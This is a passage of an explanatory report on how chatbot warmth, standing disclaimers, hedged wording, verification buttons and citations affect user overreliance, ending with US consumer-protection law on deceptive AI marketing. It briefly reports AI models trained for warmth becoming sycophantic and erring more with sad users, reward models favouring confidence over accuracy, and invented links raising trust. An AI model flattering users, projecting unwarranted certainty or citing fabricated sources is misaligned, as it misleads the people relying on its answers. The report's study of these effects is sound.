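Together with the work on warmth training, this suggests that warmth can lead indirectly to misplaced trust. Training for warmth can make a model more agreeable, and people trust an agreeable model more even when it is wrong. No single experiment has tested both steps. The warmth training involved factual questions with known answers, while the trust studies involved personal conflicts, where flattery is harder to detect. But companies have an incentive to keep models agreeable, because participants were also about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that took their side.

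### The case for a kind manner

A polite chatbot misled people less than a neutral one in an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reported in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. In the experiment, 196 students at a public university and a military academy took a quiz of 30 difficult questions. Some students worked alone, and the rest had help from a simulated chatbot with either a polite or a neutral tone. The chatbot gave a wrong but plausible answer to nine of the questions.

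Students who used the polite chatbot were modestly better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, and generally more cautious about accepting its answers. The first effect is more valuable. The researchers' explanation is that a blunt tone can make people feel ignorant, so they rely on the chatbot, while a polite tone leaves their confidence intact.

The wording of the answers suggests a more ordinary explanation. The researchers had a chatbot insert polite phrases into existing text, and the results could be strange. In one example, a false account of who designed Hearst Castle, a Californian mansion, ended with a line, absent from the neutral version, saying that the supposed architect's forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry". A student could well have become suspicious because the polite answer was clumsy, or because it practically invited them to look further.

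"With respect" is also more formal and distant than "Amazing question!" and a row of emojis, so the result does not contradict the finding that people agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers. Earlier research on politeness in machines is also mixed. Pak and colleagues describe a worrying result from a flight-simulator study, in which people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation.

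A better argument for warmth is that people may tell a friendly chatbot more, and the quality of its answer depends on what they tell it. People in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left out details that the models needed, and the health workers in Rajasthan felt freer to ask a friendly chatbot about sensitive subjects. If a kind manner gets someone to mention an embarrassing symptom, or to ask at all, it could improve their decision even if it also makes them a little too trusting. Most of these experiments fixed the question in advance, so they could not measure this benefit.

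However, people who feel safe enough to describe their symptoms may also say that they are frightened or sad, and Ibrahim and colleagues found one of the largest increases in warm models' errors when users expressed sadness. The emotional remarks in their tests added nothing the model needed, but a real patient's disclosure might contain a vital detail. Whether the extra information outweighs the extra errors probably depends on how the company made its chatbot warm. Putting careful wording around a fixed answer is much less risky than training a model to be agreeable.

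## Whether standing disclaimers reduce reliance

However warm or expert a chatbot sounds, its maker usually displays a standing disclaimer, a fixed notice that the chatbot's answers may be wrong. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Whatever its value as a legal defence, a disclaimer like this protects users only if it changes what they do.

A standing disclaimer might make users more reluctant to follow the chatbot, or it might get them to check its answers. Checking is more useful because it can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas general reluctance leads them to reject right answers too.

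### Where a footer fails

As Todkar explains in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), drawing on earlier research on warnings, a disclaimer works only if people notice it, understand it, think it relevant to their decision and act on it. Some people drop out at each step, so the losses compound. If 70% of users got past each step, only 24% would check an answer.

A notice at the bottom of the screen is easy to overlook because users are reading the answer above it. Users who do read it can't tell from the wording how much to worry, since "can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot whether it errs once in a thousand answers or once in three. "Check important info" leaves users to decide what is important, and a question that seems routine may matter a great deal.

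The biggest weakness of standing disclaimers is that the same footer appears under right and wrong answers, so it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A warning icon beside a doubtful sentence, or a button that checks it, would at least draw attention to a specific claim. Users who do become doubtful still have to consult another source, and many won't, just as most participants in the coffee experiment opened none of the links.

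### Seeing the same warning every day

People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's brain response to computer security warnings weakened by the second showing and kept weakening with each repetition. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, so some users may be used to a chatbot's footer before they first see it.

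Attention to a warning recovers after a period without it, but a permanent footer provides no such break. The comparison with security warnings is imperfect, because a weaker brain response doesn't prove that people ignore a warning. Security warnings also tend to interrupt what people are doing, so a footer, which doesn't, probably gets less attention to begin with.

Habituation makes the experiments on disclaimers harder to interpret. Most of them last a single session, so they may overstate how much a notice affects someone who has seen it every day for months. Experiments with ChatGPT's own notice may instead understate its effect, because participants in the group without the warning have probably seen it many times in everyday use. If so, these experiments measure the effect of showing the notice once more rather than its full effect.

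### A caveat that left trust unchanged

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. One group first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer.

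The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was below the threshold set in advance for a meaningful effect. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly linked to their ratings.

Many participants seem to have missed or forgotten the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they remembered it. But the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded those people. Noticing the warning was apparently not enough, although an effect would have been harder to detect in the smaller group. The chatbot's information was correct, so the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer protects people from errors, and a disclaimer that made participants believe the chatbot less would have left them worse informed.

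Greussing and colleagues ran a second experiment in February 2024, with 1,059 people and no disclaimer. They attributed the same information either to the chatbot ChatAI or to a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. Participants also found the information more credible when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. Companies control a chatbot's identity and how fast its answers appear, and either may affect trust more than a disclaimer does.

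### ChatGPT's own notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the actual wording of ChatGPT's disclaimer and measured decisions instead of ratings. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students read three short cases, each made deliberately ambiguous by including signs of two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw a message attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and they could then switch. For a randomly chosen group, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." appeared prominently with the message.

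Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. The trial found no sign that the warning works, but it can't rule out that the warning halves the switch rate, to roughly 8%, or doubles it, to roughly 32%. The title's claim that such warnings "fail" is therefore too strong.

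The weight of advice averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier judge-advisor research. The comparison is loose because these students could only keep or switch their answers. Still, they clearly gave ChatGPT's opinion little weight, and they switched far less often than people did in the quiz about countries' populations.

Kıyak and colleagues infer that the students found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly reduce its influence further. That is plausible, but to test it they would need a second group that trusted ChatGPT more. The trial cannot show how a warning affects people who defer heavily, who most need one. It also measures reliance but not overreliance, because the case was deliberately ambiguous and neither diagnosis was plainly wrong.

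The warning may have made students think more about ChatGPT's advice. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the students with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, the warning encouraged students to argue with the advice but didn't change how often they took it.

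The notice did no better in a study of the general public. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. The study divided 603 Americans into six groups of about 100. One group read the article and then ChatGPT's notice. Another read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems can be biased or wrong before reading the article. Participants then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the theory.

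The notice had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. The longer explanation lowered trust in AI, but its readers agreed with the claims about as much as people who had read no warning. They had understood the explanation well enough to become more suspicious of AI in general, but they probably lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with this particular article.

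A second experiment, with 620 people and a new article, supports that interpretation. This time, one group afterwards read a short debunking that summarised criticisms of the theory and said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The debunking reduced agreement with the claims, and combining it with the general explanation reduced agreement further, to about the level of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

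Agreement is an imperfect sign that people were misled, since they can favour such tax cuts for their own reasons. Debunking is also a limited substitute for a footer, because someone must first find out that the answer is wrong.

### Telling people to be suspicious

An explicit instruction to be sceptical might work better than a mild notice. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction in four experiments with a total of 131 people. Participants sorted images, either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and fake. They worked alone first and then, in a later session, with advice from a supposed AI image classifier rather than a chatbot. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

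All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting such errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction helped in only one of the four experiments. Across all four, people who received it gained slightly less from correct advice than the others did, and lost about as much from wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau conclude that it did more harm than good, but it seems to have done very little, since both groups switched answers about equally often. When the AI wrongly contradicted an answer from the first session, the cautioned group adopted its advice 34.3% of the time and the other group 34.8%. When the AI was right, the figures were 74.4% and 74.0%.

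Both groups told good advice from bad fairly well, probably because they could judge the images for themselves. A warning therefore had less room to help than it would with a factual question that the user can't answer. Participants also received the instruction only at the start of a session with 216 images, so they may have stopped thinking about it.

Older research on chatbots gave a similar result. In 2024, Metzger, Miller, Baumann and Kraus studied whether disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations and an authoritative style change how persuasive it is. According to Peters and Scharlau, a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to what the chatbot said.

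### A reminder at the end of every answer

The most encouraging evidence comes from disclaimers within the answer itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They used GPT-4o as the advisor in this judge-advisor experiment and arranged for good and bad advice to appear about equally often.

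One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. For a second group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context. The other two groups saw either highlighting on words that the model was unsure of or reasoning that stopped short of stating the answer. On the LSAT questions, participants who disagreed with the advice responded as follows:

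| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed wrong advice less often, but correct advice no less often. Leaving out the answer and highlighting each seemed to reduce how often people followed both kinds of advice.

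There are reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Leaving out the answer produced almost as high a ratio, so the experiment does not show that the reminder works better. The researchers also made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one of them could easily reach p = 0.04 by chance. People who saw the reminder did not score significantly better on the LSAT task than people who saw the plain advice. In the jar task, the reminder made people move less towards the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

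Even if the benefit is real, it may not extend to a footer. The reminder that Bo and colleagues tested came at the end of the answer and gave a reason the answer might not fit the reader's case. The researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could "verify" an answer only by thinking it through again. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore it. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users or in short interactions.

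An earlier experiment, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar reminder in a real course. In it, 199 computer science students in Canada had a tutor built on GPT-4 to help with an assignment. For some of them, the tutor ended each reply with a warning to check its accuracy. The tutor often explained the first question badly. After consulting it, students scored 0.10 marks lower on average on a one-mark question, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

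Of the students who saw disclaimers, 42% left their answer to that question unchanged, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The difference is small, but changing fewer answers was probably wise in this case. The researchers suggest that disclaimers may reduce overreliance. However, some students did not want to be responsible for verifying the tutor's answers at all, which is a problem for any warning that relies on users to check them.

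### Whether a disclaimer can raise trust

A disclaimer could even backfire. We often think better of people who admit they might be wrong, and users may respond to a chatbot in the same way. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". In the study, 52 people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

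The ratings do not establish such an effect. Trust in the AI passages averaged 3.84 out of 5, but this average combines passages with and without disclaimers, so it cannot show whether the warning affected trust. Todkar also compared how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, and found no significant difference between the placements. People reported an influence of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, only slightly less than the 3.40 they reported for bold type, so we can learn little from these ratings about what a disclaimer does. The idea that disclaimers seem honest is reasonable, but here it rests on comments from a small and highly educated sample.

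Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to read 15 chatbot replies about symptoms such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The researchers describe the effect of disclaimers as mixed.

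The study can't isolate that effect, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not vary the disclaimer independently of the advice. Six of the seven replies with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without one, and bad advice may itself make people want a second opinion. The inaccurate reply with a disclaimer, which described heartburn as "never dangerous", produced the highest figure, 89%, but 77% of participants had recognised the advice as inaccurate, so the disclaimer may have contributed little to that result. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, everyone read the replies in the same order, and participants only said what they would do.

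### Marketing and disclaimers together

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, but only three of the 18 studies in their main table tested one (Kıyak and colleagues; Spearing and colleagues; Bo, Wan and Anderson). The medical trial was also too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that standing disclaimers have no reliable effect than the claim that they have no effect at all.

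Outside the laboratory, users see advertising as well as disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets the system, and they argue that this marketing can suppress the doubt a disclaimer should raise. If a company promotes its chatbot as reliable or already vetted, users may assume that someone has checked the answers for them. A person who has heard Altman call GPT-5 a PhD-level expert could notice and understand the footer but decide that it doesn't apply to a simple question. The 18 studies don't test this argument, since none of them varied how a company marketed its system.

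None of the experiments described here varied a company's marketing and a disclaimer together. Spearing and colleagues could have done so, because one of their groups read a 169-word passage on the advantages of AI, including companies' safeguards, but no group read both this passage and ChatGPT's notice. The passage did not raise trust on its own, so combining the two would have revealed little about marketing that does raise trust.

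Todkar combined disclaimers with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" and "millions of people". Participants reported almost the same influence from the disclaimer with these phrases (3.26 out of 5) as without them (3.23). But the phrases promoted the advice in a passage, not the product that gave it, and people also reported, on the same measure, being influenced by disclaimers that weren't there. A proper test would randomly assign both the advertising and the standing disclaimer, mix right answers with wrong ones, and record which answers people checked.

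## Which warnings and checks work better than small print

A company can also attach a warning, or a way to check the answer, to the answer itself. This might make users doubt the answer, look it up or stop following it, ideally only when it is wrong.

### A button that checks the answer

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar compared a warning with a check. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, received a false answer and rated the assistant's credibility. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. Some participants had no way of checking the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to press it, and the rest had to.

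The conversational style made false answers more credible, even the absurd claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. According to the journal article, conversation did this by weakening people's belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, Liao and Sundar instead credited social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Both explanations may be right, but the change is a reason to treat either one cautiously.

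Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, not among those who just saw the icon, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State's report on the study (McVerry, 2026). Nearly half of people checked when they had the choice, and those who did were also less likely to accept the false claims.

This does not prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who choose to check may already have been more doubtful. If half of a group would rate the assistant 3 out of 7, the other half would rate it 5, and only the doubters click, then those who click will average 3 and the rest 5, even if they learn nothing from the button. The whole group will still average 4, the same as a similar group without a button. Random assignment spreads doubters evenly across groups, so comparing whole groups avoids this problem. The compulsory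 check allows that comparison because everyone had to click, but Liao and Sundar's main claim is about people who acted on the button, not everyone who was offered it.

All the answers were false, so the experiment also can't show whether a check makes people reject correct answers, which a good check should confirm.

Another weakness of an optional button is that people mostly check answers they already doubt. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), tested this with 1,417 people in Germany, using AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. Neither a notice to verify nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People already sceptical of an answer were more likely to check it. A check therefore works best alongside something that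 makes people doubt the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Answers that admit uncertainty

A chatbot's own wording can lead users to doubt its answers. For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Everyone could use other sources.

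For two of the groups, half the answers expressed uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers added these phrases to right and wrong answers alike, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also got more questions right, at 72.8% against 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI got 74.2% right, so even first-person hedges only brought users back to roughly the accuracy they would have had without the system.

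Within each group, people's accuracy depended on whether a particular answer was hedged:

| Wording of the hedge | System right, no hedge | System right, hedged | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges thus led people to reject some correct answers, although the group that saw first-person hedges did no worse overall on questions the system got right. In the estimates for first-person hedges, users give 3.0 fewer correct answers per 100 questions the system gets right and 8.4 more per 100 it gets wrong. Hedging every answer therefore helps only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time hedged everything, its users would lose about 2.7 correct answers per 100 questions and gain only 0.8. The 74% threshold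 is rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but current chatbots exceed it on many kinds of question.

Hedges also seemed to encourage checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web searches for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They did not click the system's own links significantly more often.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

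Hedging is more useful when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. The probability a language model assigns to an answer partly tracks whether the answer is correct, so it can help identify which answers to hedge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches users. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would receive a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The internal confidence of three older models scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%.

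The models' explanations left out much of what the models could have conveyed about their own errors. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write explanations expressing low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". To simulate models whose wording matches their internal confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

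However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Matched wording should help more when users can look up the answer, but the simulation did not test this.

Highlighting doubtful words is another way to show a model's confidence. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested it in a larger experiment on the design of AI search, with 4,927 American adults. Highlighting lowered trust, even when some of the highlights marked text in which the system was highly confident. People also clicked on results less and spent less time on them, so although they trusted the results less, they did less to check them.

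In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more. Marking relations within the answer as uncertain did not increase agreement, but it led people to click fewer links and search the web less. The study suggests that people may rely on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead of seeking independent evidence. Perhaps they also assume that unmarked text is reliable. If so, the marks could make a confidently wrong model more misleading.

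### Reminders, descriptions and forced pauses

In the 2024 classroom experiment by Bo and colleagues, students whose tutor added a reminder to every reply lost an average of 0.05 marks after consulting the tutor, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Students who saw reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 for those who didn't. The researchers suggest that the reminders may have prompted students to explain themselves more fully. The tutor handled the question badly, so the experiment couldn't show whether reminders would also make students ignore good advice.

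The same experiment tested descriptions of the tutor. Before using it, some students read its full instructions, others read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and a control group read an unrelated text. Neither description improved students' answers. Students who read the full instructions became less overconfident than the control group, but the descriptions seemed to raise expectations that the tutor could not meet. Students who had read a description later lowered their ratings of its helpfulness by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 in the control group.

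These texts described what the tutor was for and what it would refuse to do, rather than where it makes mistakes. Li and Aral tested Google's explanation of its AI search, which came closer to describing mistakes. It had no average effect on trust but increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. The explanation listed drawbacks as well as benefits, but it also included a reassurance that "high quality web results" reduce errors. New users may have remembered the reassurance better than the caveats.

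Like the disclaimer about data sources that Greussing and colleagues tested, these descriptions did not specify which questions to check. A notice that a chatbot often gets voter registration deadlines wrong would be more useful, because it would direct voters to the one fact they need to look up without giving them reason to distrust everything else. A company could write such notices from its own test results, but would have to update them as the model changed.

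A forced pause gives people time to think before they accept an answer. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think for themselves, can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Students in the classroom experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on the page describing their tutor, but this wait came before they had seen any answers, and the experiment did not test its effect separately.

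A pause just before someone acts on an answer should work better, but only for people who can use the time. Twenty seconds is enough to redo the sum on a bill, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know a registration deadline. For factual questions, requiring a check, as in Liao and Sundar's experiment, is therefore more promising than requiring a wait.

### Sources that people open and sources they only see

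Links to sources give users a way to check an answer, but in the coffee experiment they also reassured some people who never opened them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the overall effect on reliance. They asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional model. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants agreed with them as follows:

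| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart as well as making them more cautious. Explanations made people agree more with both. The researchers assigned the sources at random, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between people who chose to click and people who didn't.

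The benefit was limited, since people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers even with sources. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were relevant web pages, while for others they came at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

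People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%), even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. Those who checked reported less trust, but Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of existing distrust. This is also the alternative explanation for Liao and Sundar's result. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers with no citations.

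Li and Aral found an even stronger effect of appearance in their experiment. Links made people trust AI search answers more, and invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some scrutiny.

These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded whether people accepted answers known to be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also used real, mostly accurate links, so anyone who opened one could often find the correct answer. In the same experiment, 29 participants said they had rejected answers that lacked sources, so links also had some effect as a sign of credibility.

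The overall effect of links depends on how many people open them. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer with links to accurate pages that contradict it. The links raise acceptance of the answer by 5 percentage points among people who don't open them and lower it by 40 points among those who do. If 25% of people open a link, overall acceptance falls by about 6 points. If only 10% do, it rises by half a point.

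Bad links are worse because an invented source can make an answer look reliable to everyone who doesn't open it. People who do open it learn that the source is useless, but not whether the answer is right. A company that adds citations should check that the pages exist and support the answer. It could also quote the relevant passage beside each claim so that users could check more with less effort, although none of these experiments tested that.

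### What checking costs

Checking sources takes time. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who saw answers without an explanation took longer when the answers came with sources, by about 11 seconds if the answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. People spent 2.11 minutes on questions where they opened a source and 1.08 minutes on questions where they opened none.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong one time in ten and checking an answer takes about a minute. Someone who checks every answer will spend about ten minutes for each error they catch, which is reasonable for questions about medicine but a lot of time for a pub quiz. If the chatbot flags 20 of every 100 answers as doubtful, and those 20 include six of the ten errors, checking only the flagged answers would take just over three minutes per error caught, but the user would miss the other four errors. Reasonably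 accurate warnings on particular answers can therefore save users effort as well as protect them.

Safeguards can also make a product less appealing. In the 2024 medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce it, but they did less to improve accuracy. One participant called the first-person version "very non-committal". The system hedged half its answers at random. A chatbot that hedged only with good reason might annoy people less.

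People were most likely to resist a wrong answer when it came with sources but no explanation. Yet they rated answers with both sources and an explanation as better justified (5.44 out of 7 for wrong answers, compared with 3.90 for sources alone). Leaving out the explanation also made people less likely to accept right answers, so providing both may be better for a chatbot that is usually right.

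Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid friction, and a company that adds it alone may lose users to competitors. Training can also make a chatbot less cautious without anyone deciding that it should be. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are right. Reward models, which score answers during training, tend to favour certainty over accuracy.

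Citations are an exception because they can both protect users and make a product more attractive. In Li and Aral's experiment, citations made people more willing to trust and share the AI's answers. But people responded equally well to valid and invalid links, so a company can gain users' trust by adding links without doing the more expensive work of making sure they support the answer.

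## When the law treats chatbot marketing and persona design as deceptive

Companies profit when users trust a chatbot, whether or not its answers are reliable. Consumer-protection law limits how companies may win that trust. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and attorneys general enforce similar laws in all fifty states.

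A company can legally sell a chatbot that makes mistakes, but it breaks these laws if it misleads people about something that matters to them, such as how accurate or safe the chatbot is.

### How the American test works

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) divides the federal test for deception into three parts. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and the point is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's choice.

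Suppose an app advertises that pharmacists check its chatbot's answers, but none do. The claim is likely to mislead people, they would be reasonable to believe it, and many would choose the app because of it. A company can also deceive by leaving something out. If pharmacists check one answer in a thousand, "pharmacists check our answers" is literally true, but most readers will assume they check far more.

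The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that its claim misled a particular customer. When an advertisement targets a group such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

Like the National Advertising Division in the Copilot case, the FTC and the courts judge an advertisement by its net impression. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

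FleetCor, for example, sold fuel cards to businesses. Its advertisements promised savings on every gallon and no transaction fees, while small print limited those promises. In August 2022 a federal judge in Atlanta ruled without a trial for the FTC in its case against the company, finding that the disclaimers were too small and too hard to understand to change the message of the advertisements.

Fine print can be a problem even when it's large enough to read, because it may contradict the promise it accompanies. An ad for "free delivery" does this if a note adds that delivery costs $5. A note that limits the offer to "orders over $20" only narrows the promise, and customers can act on both parts.

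General praise, which lawyers call "puffery", usually escapes the test because they assume that reasonable people don't rely on boasts that nobody could prove or disprove. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only an opinion on its own, but became misleading when the company used it with advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut, which had sued under a different federal law, still lost because it had not proved that the claim affected what customers bought.

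### An expert in anything, with a footer

Altman described GPT-5 as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything," and ChatGPT's footer says "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Together, these statements are a useful test case for when the law treats chatbot marketing as deceptive.

A reasonable listener could take the claim to mean that GPT-5 answers questions in any field about as well as someone with a doctorate in that field. Few people would take it to mean that GPT-5 never errs, since human experts err too. OpenAI's own results support the first reading for difficult science questions, but in its test of professional work, GPT-5 did at least as well as experts in only about half the cases.

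The claim is probably material. In the travel-bot experiments, people who only read a description were much more interested in trying a competent character than an incompetent one. Someone who expects an expert may also see less need to check the answers.

The footer does little to correct this impression. Users see it in the product, after they have heard the claim, and it doesn't contradict the claim, since PhD-level experts also make mistakes. To correct the impression, it would have to state the missing fact, such as the result on professional work. The experiments on standing disclaimers also give a court little reason to assume the footer changes how people use the answers.

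OpenAI's best defence would be that the claim is puffery. There is no agreed test of what makes a chatbot "PhD-level", and "in anything" sounds like a salesman's exaggeration. But the word "legitimate" makes the comparison sound serious, and OpenAI announced benchmark scores alongside it. As with the pizza slogan, the measurements could make a vague boast look like a factual claim. The boast would probably survive a legal challenge on its own, but it would be more vulnerable in an advertisement that also cited the scores.

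The test therefore works best on precise claims. If OpenAI's figure of 45% fewer factual errors were wrong, a regulator could prove it. Proving that a cheerful tone or a vague comparison misleads people is much harder.

### What the FTC has done

In 2023, the FTC published several blog posts advising companies on AI. One of them, *The Luring Test*, warned that people may trust a machine's answers too much because machines seem impartial, and that personal pronouns and emojis can make them trust a chatbot more. It also reminded companies that the FTC often brings cases over designs that trick people into harmful choices.

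In March 2025, under new leadership, the FTC took down several hundred guidance posts from the previous four years, including its advice on AI. The posts were not binding, and Section 5 did not change, but companies lost the clearest official account of how Section 5 might apply to a chatbot's manner.

The FTC's enforcement has concentrated on what companies claim. In September 2024, it announced five cases under Operation AI Comply. The most relevant was against DoNotPay, which sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers of the service's limits. The order, which became final in early 2025, also forbids the company from claiming without evidence that the service can replace a professional.

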